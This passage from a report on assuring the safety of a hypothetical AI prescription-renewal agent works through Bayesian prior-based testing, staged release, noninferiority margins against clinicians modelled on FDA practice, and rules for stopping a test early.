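A failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing this method requires. If the assessor assumes that no agent can fail less than once in a billion renewals, one severe failure raises the requirement from 7,500 renewals to about 123,000, compared with 47,400 in a classical test that permits one failure. This happens because the least favourable assumption is now that an agent meeting the target would almost never fail, which makes the failure strong evidence that the tested agent does not meet it. For cars that had caused 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculated that an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

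### Where the confidence could come from

Engineers have been badly wrong about systems they had checked thoroughly. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. A company that claims 90% confidence in its renewal agent should therefore be able to explain where that confidence comes from.

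Zhao and colleagues are most hopeful about adding simple checks around the model. Nobody can yet prove that a large machine-learning system is correct, but engineers can verify a simple program that stops a car in front of an obstacle. The renewal agent could have a similar program that blocks any renewal that would result in a drug combination on a list of dangerous ones. This program would miss an interaction with a drug that the patient forgot to mention.

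A check's success rate also depends on the agent it is checking. Suppose the agent makes 100 dangerous decisions per 10,000 renewals and the check catches 99 of them. The company then improves the agent so that it makes only 10. If the check still caught 99%, one dangerous renewal per 100,000 would get through. But the improvement may have removed only obvious mistakes that the check was already catching. In that case, the check now catches 9 of the 10, and the rate remains one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues similarly argue that testers can't measure how good a driverless car's safety monitor is separately from the car it monitors.

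Records of the check's errors also need to show whether it blocked a safe renewal or let a dangerous one through, because only the second mistake harms a patient directly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when records don't distinguish the two kinds of mistake, even an assessor who tries to interpret them cautiously can be dangerously optimistic.

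**Hard limits on permissions.** If the pharmacy's software rejects every flecainide renewal from the agent, the agent can't harm anyone with flecainide, however badly it reasons. Engineers can test such a rule almost completely. Hard limits are the best of the three sources of confidence, but they cover only failures that can be recognised from the action alone. The software would still allow a blood-pressure tablet that is safe for most patients but dangerous for one with failing kidneys. Limits also remove some of the agent's benefit, since patients on flecainide would still have to find a clinician. They are most useful for narrowing the range of renewals that the company needs evidence about.

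**Earlier versions.** A company that cites the safety of its last five agents, built in the same way as the new one, would need to show that those agents were safe. Showing that even one of them met a target of one in a million would have taken 3 million clean renewals. Old evidence also counts for less after a change. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a driverless vehicle has completed 200 test scenarios in a new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence only from 84% to 90%, and further old scenarios would add little.

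None of these sources comes close to justifying 90% confidence in a failure rate of one in a million for a language-model agent that judges individual patients. Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cars and said that how to justify strong enough prior beliefs is an unsolved problem. The method is more practical for less demanding targets. An assessor with 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 would need fewer than 1,000 trials, all without failures, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

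### Earning permission in stages

A company may be able to show that a severe failure is unlikely in the next few weeks even if it can't show that its agent will be safe for years. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in this way. A thousand or so test flights may be enough to support a prediction about the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service, but not about the tens of millions of flights that a successful aircraft type will make. A clean record from those six months then supports a prediction about the next six.

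Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping and calculate how large each step can be. In the simplest version, the assessor states the probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause the failure. For the remaining probability, the method again assumes the worst case, a failure rate low enough for the system to have survived so far but high enough that it is likely to fail soon. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that there is no such fault, the system has at least a 94% chance of surviving a further period five times as long as its failure-free record.

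If the renewal agent had completed 1,000 renewals safely, it could go on to 5,000 more. If those were also safe, the total of 6,000 would support another 30,000, and 36,000 safe renewals would support another 180,000. The next table uses Bishop and colleagues' figures to show how much the size of each step depends on the prior when the company wants 95% confidence that no severe failure will occur.

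| Prior confidence that the agent can never fail severely | Further renewals allowed after 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|
| 95% | 100,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 7% | 40 |

In the top row, the permission depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed at the start. The lower rows are more interesting for AI agents because even a sceptic can allow small steps, though progress is slow. At 50%, the company could expand its total by only a fifth at a time.

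Growth uses up the allowance faster. If the number of users stays constant, a year without failures and a fivefold step support five more years of use. If the service has grown steadily from zero users and keeps growing that way, the same step covers only about 17 more months.

The assumption that a system might have no dangerous faults at all is a problem for a language-model agent. Bishop and colleagues consider it plausible for simple safety systems in places like mines and factories, but implausible for self-driving cars on public roads. They suggest assuming instead that the failure rate may be low enough to add almost nothing to the risk over the period in question. For an agent that fails once in a million renewals, this works over the next 5,000 renewals, where the added risk is 0.5%, but not over the next 180,000, where it is 16%.

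The agent and the mix of requests must also stay the same from one stage to the next. A single severe failure destroys all the confidence the company has built up, because it proves that the agent has a dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think this loss of confidence is reasonable early on, when a system that meets its target should not have failed yet, but they acknowledge that the method is inadequate later, when even a good system will eventually have an accident.

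Utah's pilot has a similar structure, growing fourfold from 250 patients to 1,000. If each patient counted as one independent trial, an evaluator would need about 91% prior confidence that the system never fails severely to be 95% confident that none of the next 1,000 patients would suffer a severe failure. The record from the first phase would also include the physicians' corrections.

### The FDA's position

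The FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010. For drugs, Bayesian methods had played only a limited role in the main trials that support approval, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) explains how companies can use Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion. The agency had already approved one such drug in 2022, Rebyota, which treats recurrent gut infections. The main analysis of its final trial included data from an earlier, smaller trial.

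The draft asks companies to choose and justify the prior before the trial. They must look for both favourable and unfavourable evidence, describe any source they left out and explain why, and show how the conclusion would change with other reasonable priors. They should also report how many patients' worth of information the prior contributes. For the renewal agent, the company would have to disclose that its 90% confidence replaces about 22,400 of the 30,000 renewals.

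Companies often have to discount older data too. The FDA gives the example of a drug that works in adults and is now being tested in children. If the adult results counted in full, they could be enough for the trial to succeed however the children responded. One remedy, called a power prior, gives each earlier patient a fraction of the weight of a new one. If the renewal company had 100,000 clean renewals from a related service and counted each as a tenth, it would have the equivalent of 10,000 and would need about 20,000 more. Other methods automatically give the old data less weight if the new results disagree with them. These methods would help little here, because a good agent and a mediocre one would both probably have no failures in a short test.

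The FDA also accepts that a trial that borrows earlier evidence may not need to meet the usual limit on false positives. If the prior is well supported, the company and the agency can agree to judge the trial by the probability that the drug works, given all the evidence. Earlier evidence can shorten the renewal test only if the regulator agrees to a similar change. If the regulator instead insists that an agent that fails at the maximum allowed rate must have no more than a 5% chance of passing, a test that permits no failures needs 30,000 renewals, however strong the earlier evidence is.

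Statisticians have found the same in drug trials, where borrowing data from earlier control groups can't increase a trial's power under the standard limit on false positives. Viele replies in *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* that this depends on what the limit is meant to control, and that borrowing can be better if the aim is fewer false conclusions overall. The argument is fair when the earlier data come from real trials with similar patients. The renewal company has no comparable record, so a regulator would have good reason to keep the 5% limit and let the company use its prior evidence to justify a small, supervised first stage.

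## The noninferiority margin between an agent and humans

To show that its agent is about as safe as clinicians, a company can measure both failure rates in a noninferiority trial. In the simplest version, it randomly assigns each request to the agent or a clinician and counts the severe failures in each group, or arm.

### The hypotheses and the decision rule

Let A be the agent's true failure rate and H the clinicians'. The margin can be a ratio, M, or a difference, d. As in the earlier tests, the company bears the burden of proof.

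| | Ratio margin | Difference margin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption (null hypothesis) | A / H ≥ M | A − H ≥ d |
| What the company has to show | A / H < M | A − H < d |

The agent passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, or for the difference, is below the margin. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so an agent exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. That is half the chance allowed in the clean-record tests, and it is what drug regulators normally use for comparisons. With a ratio margin of 1.5, a trial could end like this:

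| Estimated ratio | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 to 1.41 | Passes |
| 1.0 | 0.50 to 2.00 | Fails, because the trial was too small |
| 1.25 | 1.12 to 1.40 | Passes, although the agent is clearly worse than the clinicians |

The last result follows from the rule, although it looks odd. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a similar case and warns that a successful trial will rarely show that a new drug is "equivalent" or "similar" to the old one.

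AI researchers have begun to use these tests. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared nine agents with top human performers at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, and set a margin of one point on a scale of understanding. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested whether keeping agents within a fixed policy made them less useful, with a margin of 0.10 in the average score. Its 15 tasks were too few to settle the question. Four of the six sets of runs failed the test only because the interval was wider than the margin, and two runs of the same configuration gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133. The study estimated that 10 to 100 times as many tasks would be needed.

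### Where the margin comes from

Drug regulators derive the margin from placebo trials. If an old drug barely works, a new one could be almost as good and still have no effect. The FDA therefore starts with M1, the old drug's entire effect compared with a placebo, and chooses M2, the largest acceptable loss of that effect.

The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points, and the FDA used this cautious figure as M1. It then decided that a new drug could lose no more than half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of more than 1.05 points, and the FDA approved the drug.

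A placebo for the renewal agent is hard to find. An agent that did nothing but refuse requests would be a poor one. It would never cause a severe failure, because the definition covers only bad renewals, so it would do better than the clinicians on this measure while leaving patients without their medicine.

Software that renews every prescription automatically is a closer match. Suppose it caused 6 severe failures per 10,000 renewals and clinicians caused 1. M1 would then be 5, the number of failures that the clinicians' judgement prevents. If the agent were allowed to lose half of that benefit, its limit would be 3.5 per 10,000. An agent that just met this limit would be better than no judgement, but would put more than three times as many patients in hospital as clinicians do. M1 therefore gives an upper limit on the margin but hardly helps to choose one below it. The FDA's guidance isn't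 meant to solve this problem, since it covers trials of whether drugs work and makes no recommendations about using noninferiority trials to assess safety.

The margin for an agent is therefore a value judgement about how many additional failures are acceptable in return for its benefits. The FDA allows a wider M2 when a new drug has another important advantage and expects a narrower one when failure is irreversible, and these considerations are still useful for agents. For the renewal agent, easier access to medicine supports a wide margin, while the possibility of death supports a narrow one. In a service that handles a million renewals a year, clinicians would cause about 100 severe failures, and a ratio margin of 1.5 would allow the agent almost 50 more. Whoever sets the margin should have to justify those extra failures before the trial starts.

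The size of the trial also influences the choice of margin. The FDA acknowledges that large heart trials rarely use a margin below half of the old drug's effect, even where a smaller one might make clinical sense, because the trial would be too big to run. AI companies will be even more tempted to choose a large margin, because severe agent failures may be much rarer than deaths after a heart attack.

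### Absolute and relative margins

A difference margin is easy to misjudge when failures are rare. In a tuberculosis example from UCSF's *Lecture 5*, the standard treatment fails in 5% of patients, and the investigators would accept a margin of 10 percentage points, so a new treatment could fail in up to 15%, three times as many. For the renewal agent, a margin of only 0.1 percentage points would allow 11 severe failures per 10,000 renewals, 11 times the clinicians' rate.

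The margin can also become too generous after the trial starts, if the control group does better than expected. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* (Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2024) found that this happens often. It converted each trial's difference margin into a ratio, using the failure rate the investigators had expected, and then applied that ratio to the observed rate. This changed the verdict in 11 of 48 comparisons. In 10 of the 11, the investigators had declared the new treatment noninferior without mentioning the problem in their conclusions, and the recalculated margin did not support them.

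In CLASP IID, a trial of a device for repairing heart valves, the investigators expected 25% of the control group to have a bad outcome and chose a margin of 15 points, which is a ratio of 1.6. Only 3 of 63 control patients, or 4.8%, had one, so the margin allowed a rate of almost 20% with the new device, four times the control rate. Keeping the ratio at 1.6 would have reduced the margin to 2.9 points. The upper end of the interval for the difference was 5.1 points, well within the original margin but above the smaller one. To meet the smaller margin, the trial would have needed about 1,500 patients instead of 180.

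A margin set as a ratio is more reliable than one set as a difference when the underlying rate changes. The FDA noticed that heart-attack deaths were falling even among patients on placebo, so streptokinase could no longer prevent as many deaths per 100 patients. The agency therefore used a ratio for the next clot-dissolving drug, tenecteplase. The older drug alteplase reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. If tenecteplase kept half of that benefit, its risk would be at most 0.89 times the placebo risk. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gave a margin of 1.14 for the risk on tenecteplase relative to alteplase. The trial's upper bound for that ratio was 1.104, which was within the margin.

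When failures are extremely rare, however, a margin set as a ratio can block an agent over a trivial difference. If clinicians failed once in 10 million renewals, a margin of 1.5 would rule out an agent that failed twice in 10 million. To pass, an agent as safe as the clinicians would need a trial with more than a billion renewals in each arm. *An Evaluation of Flexible Summary Measures for the Comparison of Binary Outcomes* (Thommes, 2015) proposed using a fixed difference when the control group's failure rate is below an agreed threshold, and a ratio otherwise. In simulations with a threshold of 7%, this raised the chance that an equally good treatment would pass by up to 40%. Thommes stressed that the method works only if the people in the trial are like those who will use the treatment.

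A threshold of 7% would be far too high for failures that put people in hospital. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, a ratio is the better main margin, because an agent may handle millions of requests and small differences add up. The company should also report the difference in failure rates, because some faults in a trial distort one measure and leave the other almost unchanged.

### Whether the trial could have found a difference

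A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference of a given size between the treatments. Without it, a finding of "no worse" is weak evidence. The FDA judges assay sensitivity by whether earlier trials reliably showed the old drug's effect, how similar the new trial is to them, and how high its quality is.

The second of these, the constancy assumption, is that the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. It can fail because medicine changes. For example, earlier trials showed that ACE inhibitors save lives in heart failure, but most of those patients were not taking other drugs that are now standard. The renewal company would face a similar problem if it took the clinicians' failure rate from old records. Suppose clinicians once made 2 severe errors per 10,000 renewals, and better pharmacy software has since halved that rate. An agent that passed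 under a limit of 3 per 10,000, set from the old rate, could make severe errors three times as often as today's clinicians. Running both arms at the same time avoids this problem.

Careless work is particularly dangerous in a noninferiority trial because it can hide a real harm and get a worse product approved. In a trial meant to show that a drug is better, it tends to hide a real benefit instead. The table shows how several faults in a trial would affect the results for an agent that fails three times as often as clinicians. Rates are per 10,000 renewals.

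| Fault in the trial | Clinicians' measured rate | Agent's measured rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Nine in ten cases are ones nobody gets wrong | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Reviewers miss half the failures | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Reviewers mistake one harmless renewal in 1,000 for a failure | 11 | 13 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Physicians take over two-thirds of the cases the agent would get wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

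Easy cases shrink the difference, so with enough renewals this agent would pass a difference margin of 0.5 per 10,000. They don't change the ratio, but they leave fewer failures from which to estimate it. False alarms pull the ratio towards 1 without changing the difference, so the agent could pass a ratio margin of 1.5. Requiring the agent to meet both margins would protect against either fault. If the cases were so easy that neither arm ever failed, the observed difference would be zero, but the agent could not pass because the ratio could not be estimated.

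**A deliberately bad agent.** Drug researchers can test assay sensitivity directly by adding a placebo arm, where that is ethical. *Active-Controlled Trial Design for HIV Prevention Trials with a Counterfactual Placebo* (Gao, Janes and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step version for trials where a placebo would be unethical. Researchers first estimate how many people would have caught HIV without protection, and check that fewer catch it on the existing drug. They go on to assess how much of that drug's benefit the new drug keeps only if the existing drug passes this check.

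The renewal company could add a third arm with a degraded agent, such as one that cannot see patients' kidney tests. If the trial can't distinguish this agent from the clinicians, it can't show that the real agent is safe. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, includes something similar, a deliberately weak entry that any serious attempt should beat.

The extra arm can be fairly small. If the degraded agent failed ten times as often as clinicians, and a large human arm had already established the clinicians' failure rate, 6,000 renewals would give about a 94% chance of detecting the difference. But detecting an agent that fails ten times as often doesn't show that the trial could detect one that fails 50% more often. If the degraded agent failed only twice as often as clinicians, and the human arm had 1.28 million renewals, the degraded agent's arm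 would need about 130,000. Neither agent should treat real patients unsupervised, so this arm would have to use past or simulated cases, or have physicians check every decision before it took effect.

**Human takeovers.** Neither margin helps when physicians take over the cases that the agent would have got wrong. Drug trials have a related problem when patients switch treatments. The treatment policy strategy counts these patients in their original group. This is cautious when a company is trying to show that a drug is better, but the FDA warns that it can produce a false finding of noninferiority. The EMA, the European drug regulator, says in a draft guideline that companies should read its advice on noninferiority together with the guidance on estimands.

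*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the claim that an AI working with a person is "no worse" than two humans at evaluating bids for contracts. The evidence came from 200 synthetic cases with no known right answers, on which the mixed team was inconsistent 0.2 percentage points less often, a difference of less than one case. Two evaluators can also agree consistently on the wrong answer, so this evidence would not support a claim about severe errors, let alone about the AI working by itself.

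### How many renewals the comparison takes

When failures are rare, the precision of the ratio of two failure rates depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. The variance of its logarithm is about 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of failures in the two arms. If the arms have the same true rate and the same size, the variance is about 4/D, where D is the total number of failures.

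To pass, the estimated ratio has to be 1.96 standard errors below the margin on the logarithmic scale. For a 90% chance of passing, the true ratio has to be another 1.28 standard errors lower. When the true ratio is 1, this gives

D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

A margin of 1.5 therefore requires about 256 failures, or 128 in each arm. At one failure per 10,000 renewals, each arm needs 1.28 million renewals.

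| Ratio margin | Total failures, if both are equally safe | Renewals per arm, if both are equally safe | Renewals per arm, if the agent fails half as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 440,000 | 164,000 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 608,000 | 192,000 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.28 million | 261,000 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 3.1 million | 345,000 |
| 1 (the agent must be safer) | Not achievable | Not achievable | 656,000 |

Even the most lenient comparison here needs far more renewals than the 30,000 in the clean-record test. At 100 renewals a day, an arm of 1.28 million would take 35 years to fill. A service handling 10,000 a day in each arm could finish in about four months, plus the 90-day follow-up. But a company would reach that volume only after a wide release, which the trial was meant to justify.

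In the last column, the agent fails half as often as clinicians. Its true ratio is then much further below the margin of 1.5, so each arm needs only 261,000 renewals. In a trial of that size, clinicians would have about 26 severe failures on average and the agent about 13. A company with a much safer agent can therefore run a comparison that would be too large for a company whose agent only matches clinicians. An agent that fails 20% more often than clinicians is still within the margin, but the trial would need about 3.9 million renewals per arm to have a 90% chance of showing it.

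If the clinicians' rate were already known exactly, the company would need only the agent's arm. About 640,000 renewals, a quarter of the two-arm total, would be enough for a margin of 1.5 with equal rates. This reduction depends on the old rate still being right and on past cases being like those in the trial.

Underpowered trials are common even in medicine. The plan for a trial of the diabetes drug Cycloset, *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability*, included a test of serious heart problems with a margin of 1.5. The investigators expected only 103 to 113 such events among more than 3,000 patients, which gave the test at least 62% power even with a more lenient 5% error rate.

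### A two-stage rule for diabetes drugs

The FDA once used ratio margins to check the safety of new type 2 diabetes drugs. In 2007, an analysis of earlier trials suggested that the widely used diabetes drug Avandia might cause heart attacks, as Mezher (2020) recounts in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*. The next year, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) required companies to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients taking a new drug with those in a control group. An independent committee had to judge each event without knowing which treatment the patient was taking.

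| Upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Run a large safety trial before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Sell the drug if its benefits justified the risk, but generally run another trial to show that the ratio was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Sell the drug if its benefits justified the risk, generally without another heart trial |

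The FDA wrote that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8.

For the second stage, the makers of sitagliptin planned the TECOS trial to collect about 611 events, the number in the table for a margin of 1.3, which meant enrolling some 14,000 people over six years. According to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the estimated ratio was 0.98, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.09. Sitagliptin met the margin because the whole interval was well below 1.3, but the interval included 1, so the trial did not show that sitagliptin was protective.

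These trials could also reveal benefits. In *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial*, the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim and its academic partners planned to test empagliflozin against the margin of 1.3 first and, if it passed, to test whether it was better than a placebo. Companies can do this without using a stricter significance threshold because they run the second test only if the drug passes the first. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* reports that, in each of two newer classes of diabetes drug, all but one trial found significantly fewer cardiovascular events.

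By 2020, none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked blood flow, such as heart attacks. The FDA withdrew the rule and replaced it with a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), that has no ratio margin. Under the draft, companies should instead study the drug for at least 4,000 patient-years in their main trials, with 1,500 patients studied for at least a year and 500 for at least two. The trials should also include at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have kidney or heart disease. The FDA's advisers had argued that further trials after approval should depend on warning signs in each drug's results.

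If the renewal agent had to meet the 2008 rule, the first stage would take about 608,000 renewals per arm and the second 3.1 million. The first stage is a weak test, because an agent with a failure rate 40% above the clinicians' would have about a one-in-three chance of passing it, but at most a 2.5% chance of passing the second. Passing the first stage, with its margin of 1.8, would therefore justify a limited release with close monitoring, as long as the company had a firm deadline for the second. Anyone who checked the results repeatedly during the trial would need a further correction.

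The FDA dropped its margins only after many large trials had produced reassuring results. AI agents have no comparable record, so the FDA's decision isn't a good argument for starting without a margin.

### Which humans to compare the agent with

A ratio of 1.5 means little unless the company specifies whose failure rate is the denominator. That choice can matter more than the margin. Suppose 10% of clinicians are hurried and make 5.5 severe errors per 10,000 renewals, while the other 90% are careful and make 0.5. If both groups handle similar caseloads, the average is 1. An agent that makes 0.75 beats the average clinician but is 50% worse than a careful one, so whether patients benefit depends on which clinicians it replaces.

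Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The government explained in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, that the average driver is a lower standard because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. Any human data used for comparison should come from drivers who are alert and follow the rules.

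Nobody has defined this driver in terms of a crash rate. The Dutch vehicle authority takes as its standard someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The British government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, safety varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The draft instead lists behaviours that assessors can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. This makes testing before release feasible, but a car can do well in the tests and still have a rare, serious fault, so the crash rate remains unknown until the cars are in use.

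A stricter comparator also makes the trial longer, because there are fewer failures to count. The table assumes a ratio margin of 1.5 and an agent exactly as safe as the people in each row. The rate for specialists is invented too.

| Comparator | Severe failures per 10,000 | Highest rate allowed | Renewals per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clinician | 1 | 1.5 | 1.28 million |
| Careful clinician | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.6 million |
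| Specialist | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.4 million |

AI researchers choose very different human baselines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, which is sensible for general abilities but useless for prescribing. *TasteVal* recruited 24 researchers from organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford, paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours, and had at least two of them attempt each task. It used only the best attempt as the baseline, which is a good way to find out what people can achieve but would be a very harsh standard for rare failures. If two clinicians each independently made a severe error once in 10,000 renewals, both would get the same renewal wrong only once in 100 million.

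The fairest comparison for the renewal agent is with the clinicians who would otherwise have handled the same requests, because it shows whether releasing the agent would prevent harm. A careful clinician is a useful second standard because patients who already have one should not be moved to something worse. A company that could run only one comparison could meet both aims by first releasing the agent where patients now get hurried reviews or none.

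### Measuring human error

Human baselines in AI research are often poorly documented. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit for participants and one gave their screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why.

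The number of clinicians matters even when the number of renewals is very large. Suppose one in ten clinicians is hurried, as in the earlier example. If 50 clinicians handled the 1.28 million renewals in the human arm, the result would depend heavily on how many of the 50 were hurried. By the design-effect formula, that arm would carry only as much information as about 190,000 independent renewals. With 1,000 clinicians, it would be equivalent to about 990,000.

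Removing difficult cases can make people look more accurate than they are. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3% of the answers were correct. The researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four got right, along with some others. Accuracy on the remaining 136 was 90.8%, so the human error rate fell by more than half even though no one had improved. This suited the researchers, who wanted questions that people find easy. If the renewal company dropped cases that clinicians got wrong, it would hold the agent to an artificially strict standard and lose the cases that matter most.

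Many errors go unnoticed, which is a bigger problem. Researchers can estimate how many by planting known mistakes and measuring the share that reviewers catch. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for an AI system that checks published AI papers. The system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Human reviewers also confirmed 263 mistakes that it had found in 60 real papers. If it missed real mistakes as often as planted ones, those papers contained about 440.

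Human reviewers can do worse. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct assessments. False alarms at that rate would make any comparison of rare failures useless. The renewal trial avoids some of these mistakes by starting with hospital admissions and deaths, which are easier to spot than a questionable decision, but reviewers still have to judge whether the renewal caused them.

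The standard that reviewers apply can change the result even more. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI products that write up medical consultations. Depending on the review standard, between 28% and 97% of the same notes were judged to contain an error. Testers can therefore use a published error rate for clinicians as a baseline only if they can apply the same standard to the agent.

Suppose the company takes the clinicians' failure rate from incident reports, which capture one failure in ten, and measures the agent's with a dedicated review that finds nine in ten. An agent as safe as the clinicians would appear to fail nine times as often, or one-ninth as often if the methods were swapped. The same reviewers should therefore judge both arms. The company can also plant known bad renewals in both sets of records to check that reviewers catch the same share in each.

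## Rules for stopping a test early

A comparison with 1.28 million renewals in each arm would take months at best, and the company will want to see the results before it ends. Someone also has to check them early in case the agent is harming patients. But each check is another chance for a bad agent to look good by luck, so a company that can stop whenever the results are favourable will pass bad agents more often than its stated error rate.

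### How repeated looks raise the error rate

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated this effect for investigators who compare two equally good treatments and test for a difference at the 5% level every time they look at the data.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
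| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false positive rises slowly with repeated looks at the results because each look reuses most of the data from the one before, but with unlimited looks it reaches 100%. When Pocock and colleagues surveyed 40 cancer trials, 33 of the investigators had analysed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

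AI developers do the same thing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and releases its agent when the number looks good enough. Extending a clean-record test after each failure has a similar effect. If the company allows itself three extensions, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 10.8% chance of passing.

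### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

The usual remedy in drug trials is a group-sequential design. Investigators fix the number of looks at the data in advance and require stronger evidence at each one than they would in a single test. They measure the evidence with a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the starting assumption were true. The table gives the largest p-value that allows stopping at each of five equally spaced looks under three common rules.

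| Look | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 (final) | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Pocock's rule makes early stopping easiest, but its final test is much stricter than usual. Pocock illustrated this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and final look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, a p-value of about 0.04. That difference would have been significant if the data had been examined only once, but it was inconclusive under the five-look rule.

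The Haybittle–Peto rule is the simplest and uses a p-value threshold of 0.001 at each early look. Four such looks add at most 0.4 percentage points to the false-positive rate, so most investigators leave the final threshold at 0.05. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts extremely strict, when a few patients can change the result, and relaxes as data accumulate. For five looks and 90% power, its maximum sample size is about 3% larger than that of a trial with no early looks, compared with about 21% larger under Pocock's rule.

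These rules assume that the looks happen on schedule. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, lets investigators recalculate the threshold for the data they have if a look comes late. Alpha is the permitted false-positive rate, and the investigators choose in advance how much of it to use by the time they have a quarter, half or all of the planned data. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives the example of a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke. Its investigators planned 690 patients and looks at 25%, 50% and 75%. At the first look, after 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004 against a threshold of 0.0125, so they stopped the trial.

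In a trial of rare failures, the amount of data is the number of failures, not renewals. The comparison with a ratio margin of 1.5 needs about 256 failures, or 263 with five O'Brien–Fleming looks. If the agent fails half as often as the clinicians, it would have about a 98% chance of passing by the second look, after roughly 700,000 renewals per arm. That is well below 1.28 million, but still far more than a company could collect before release.

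### Wald's test

Testers can also check the results after every renewal, using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Each time, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the agent is as safe as the company expects, divided by their probability if the agent is exactly at the limit. Testing continues until the ratio either rises to an upper threshold, in which case the agent passes, or falls to a lower one, in which case it fails.

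The thresholds are about (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted chance of passing an agent whose failure rate is at the limit and β is the permitted chance of failing one that is as safe as expected. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when the true failure rate is one of the two values compared.

Factories used Wald's test for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in medicine. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this is partly because the test can run for a long time when the true value lies between the two it compares.

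### Testing as a bet
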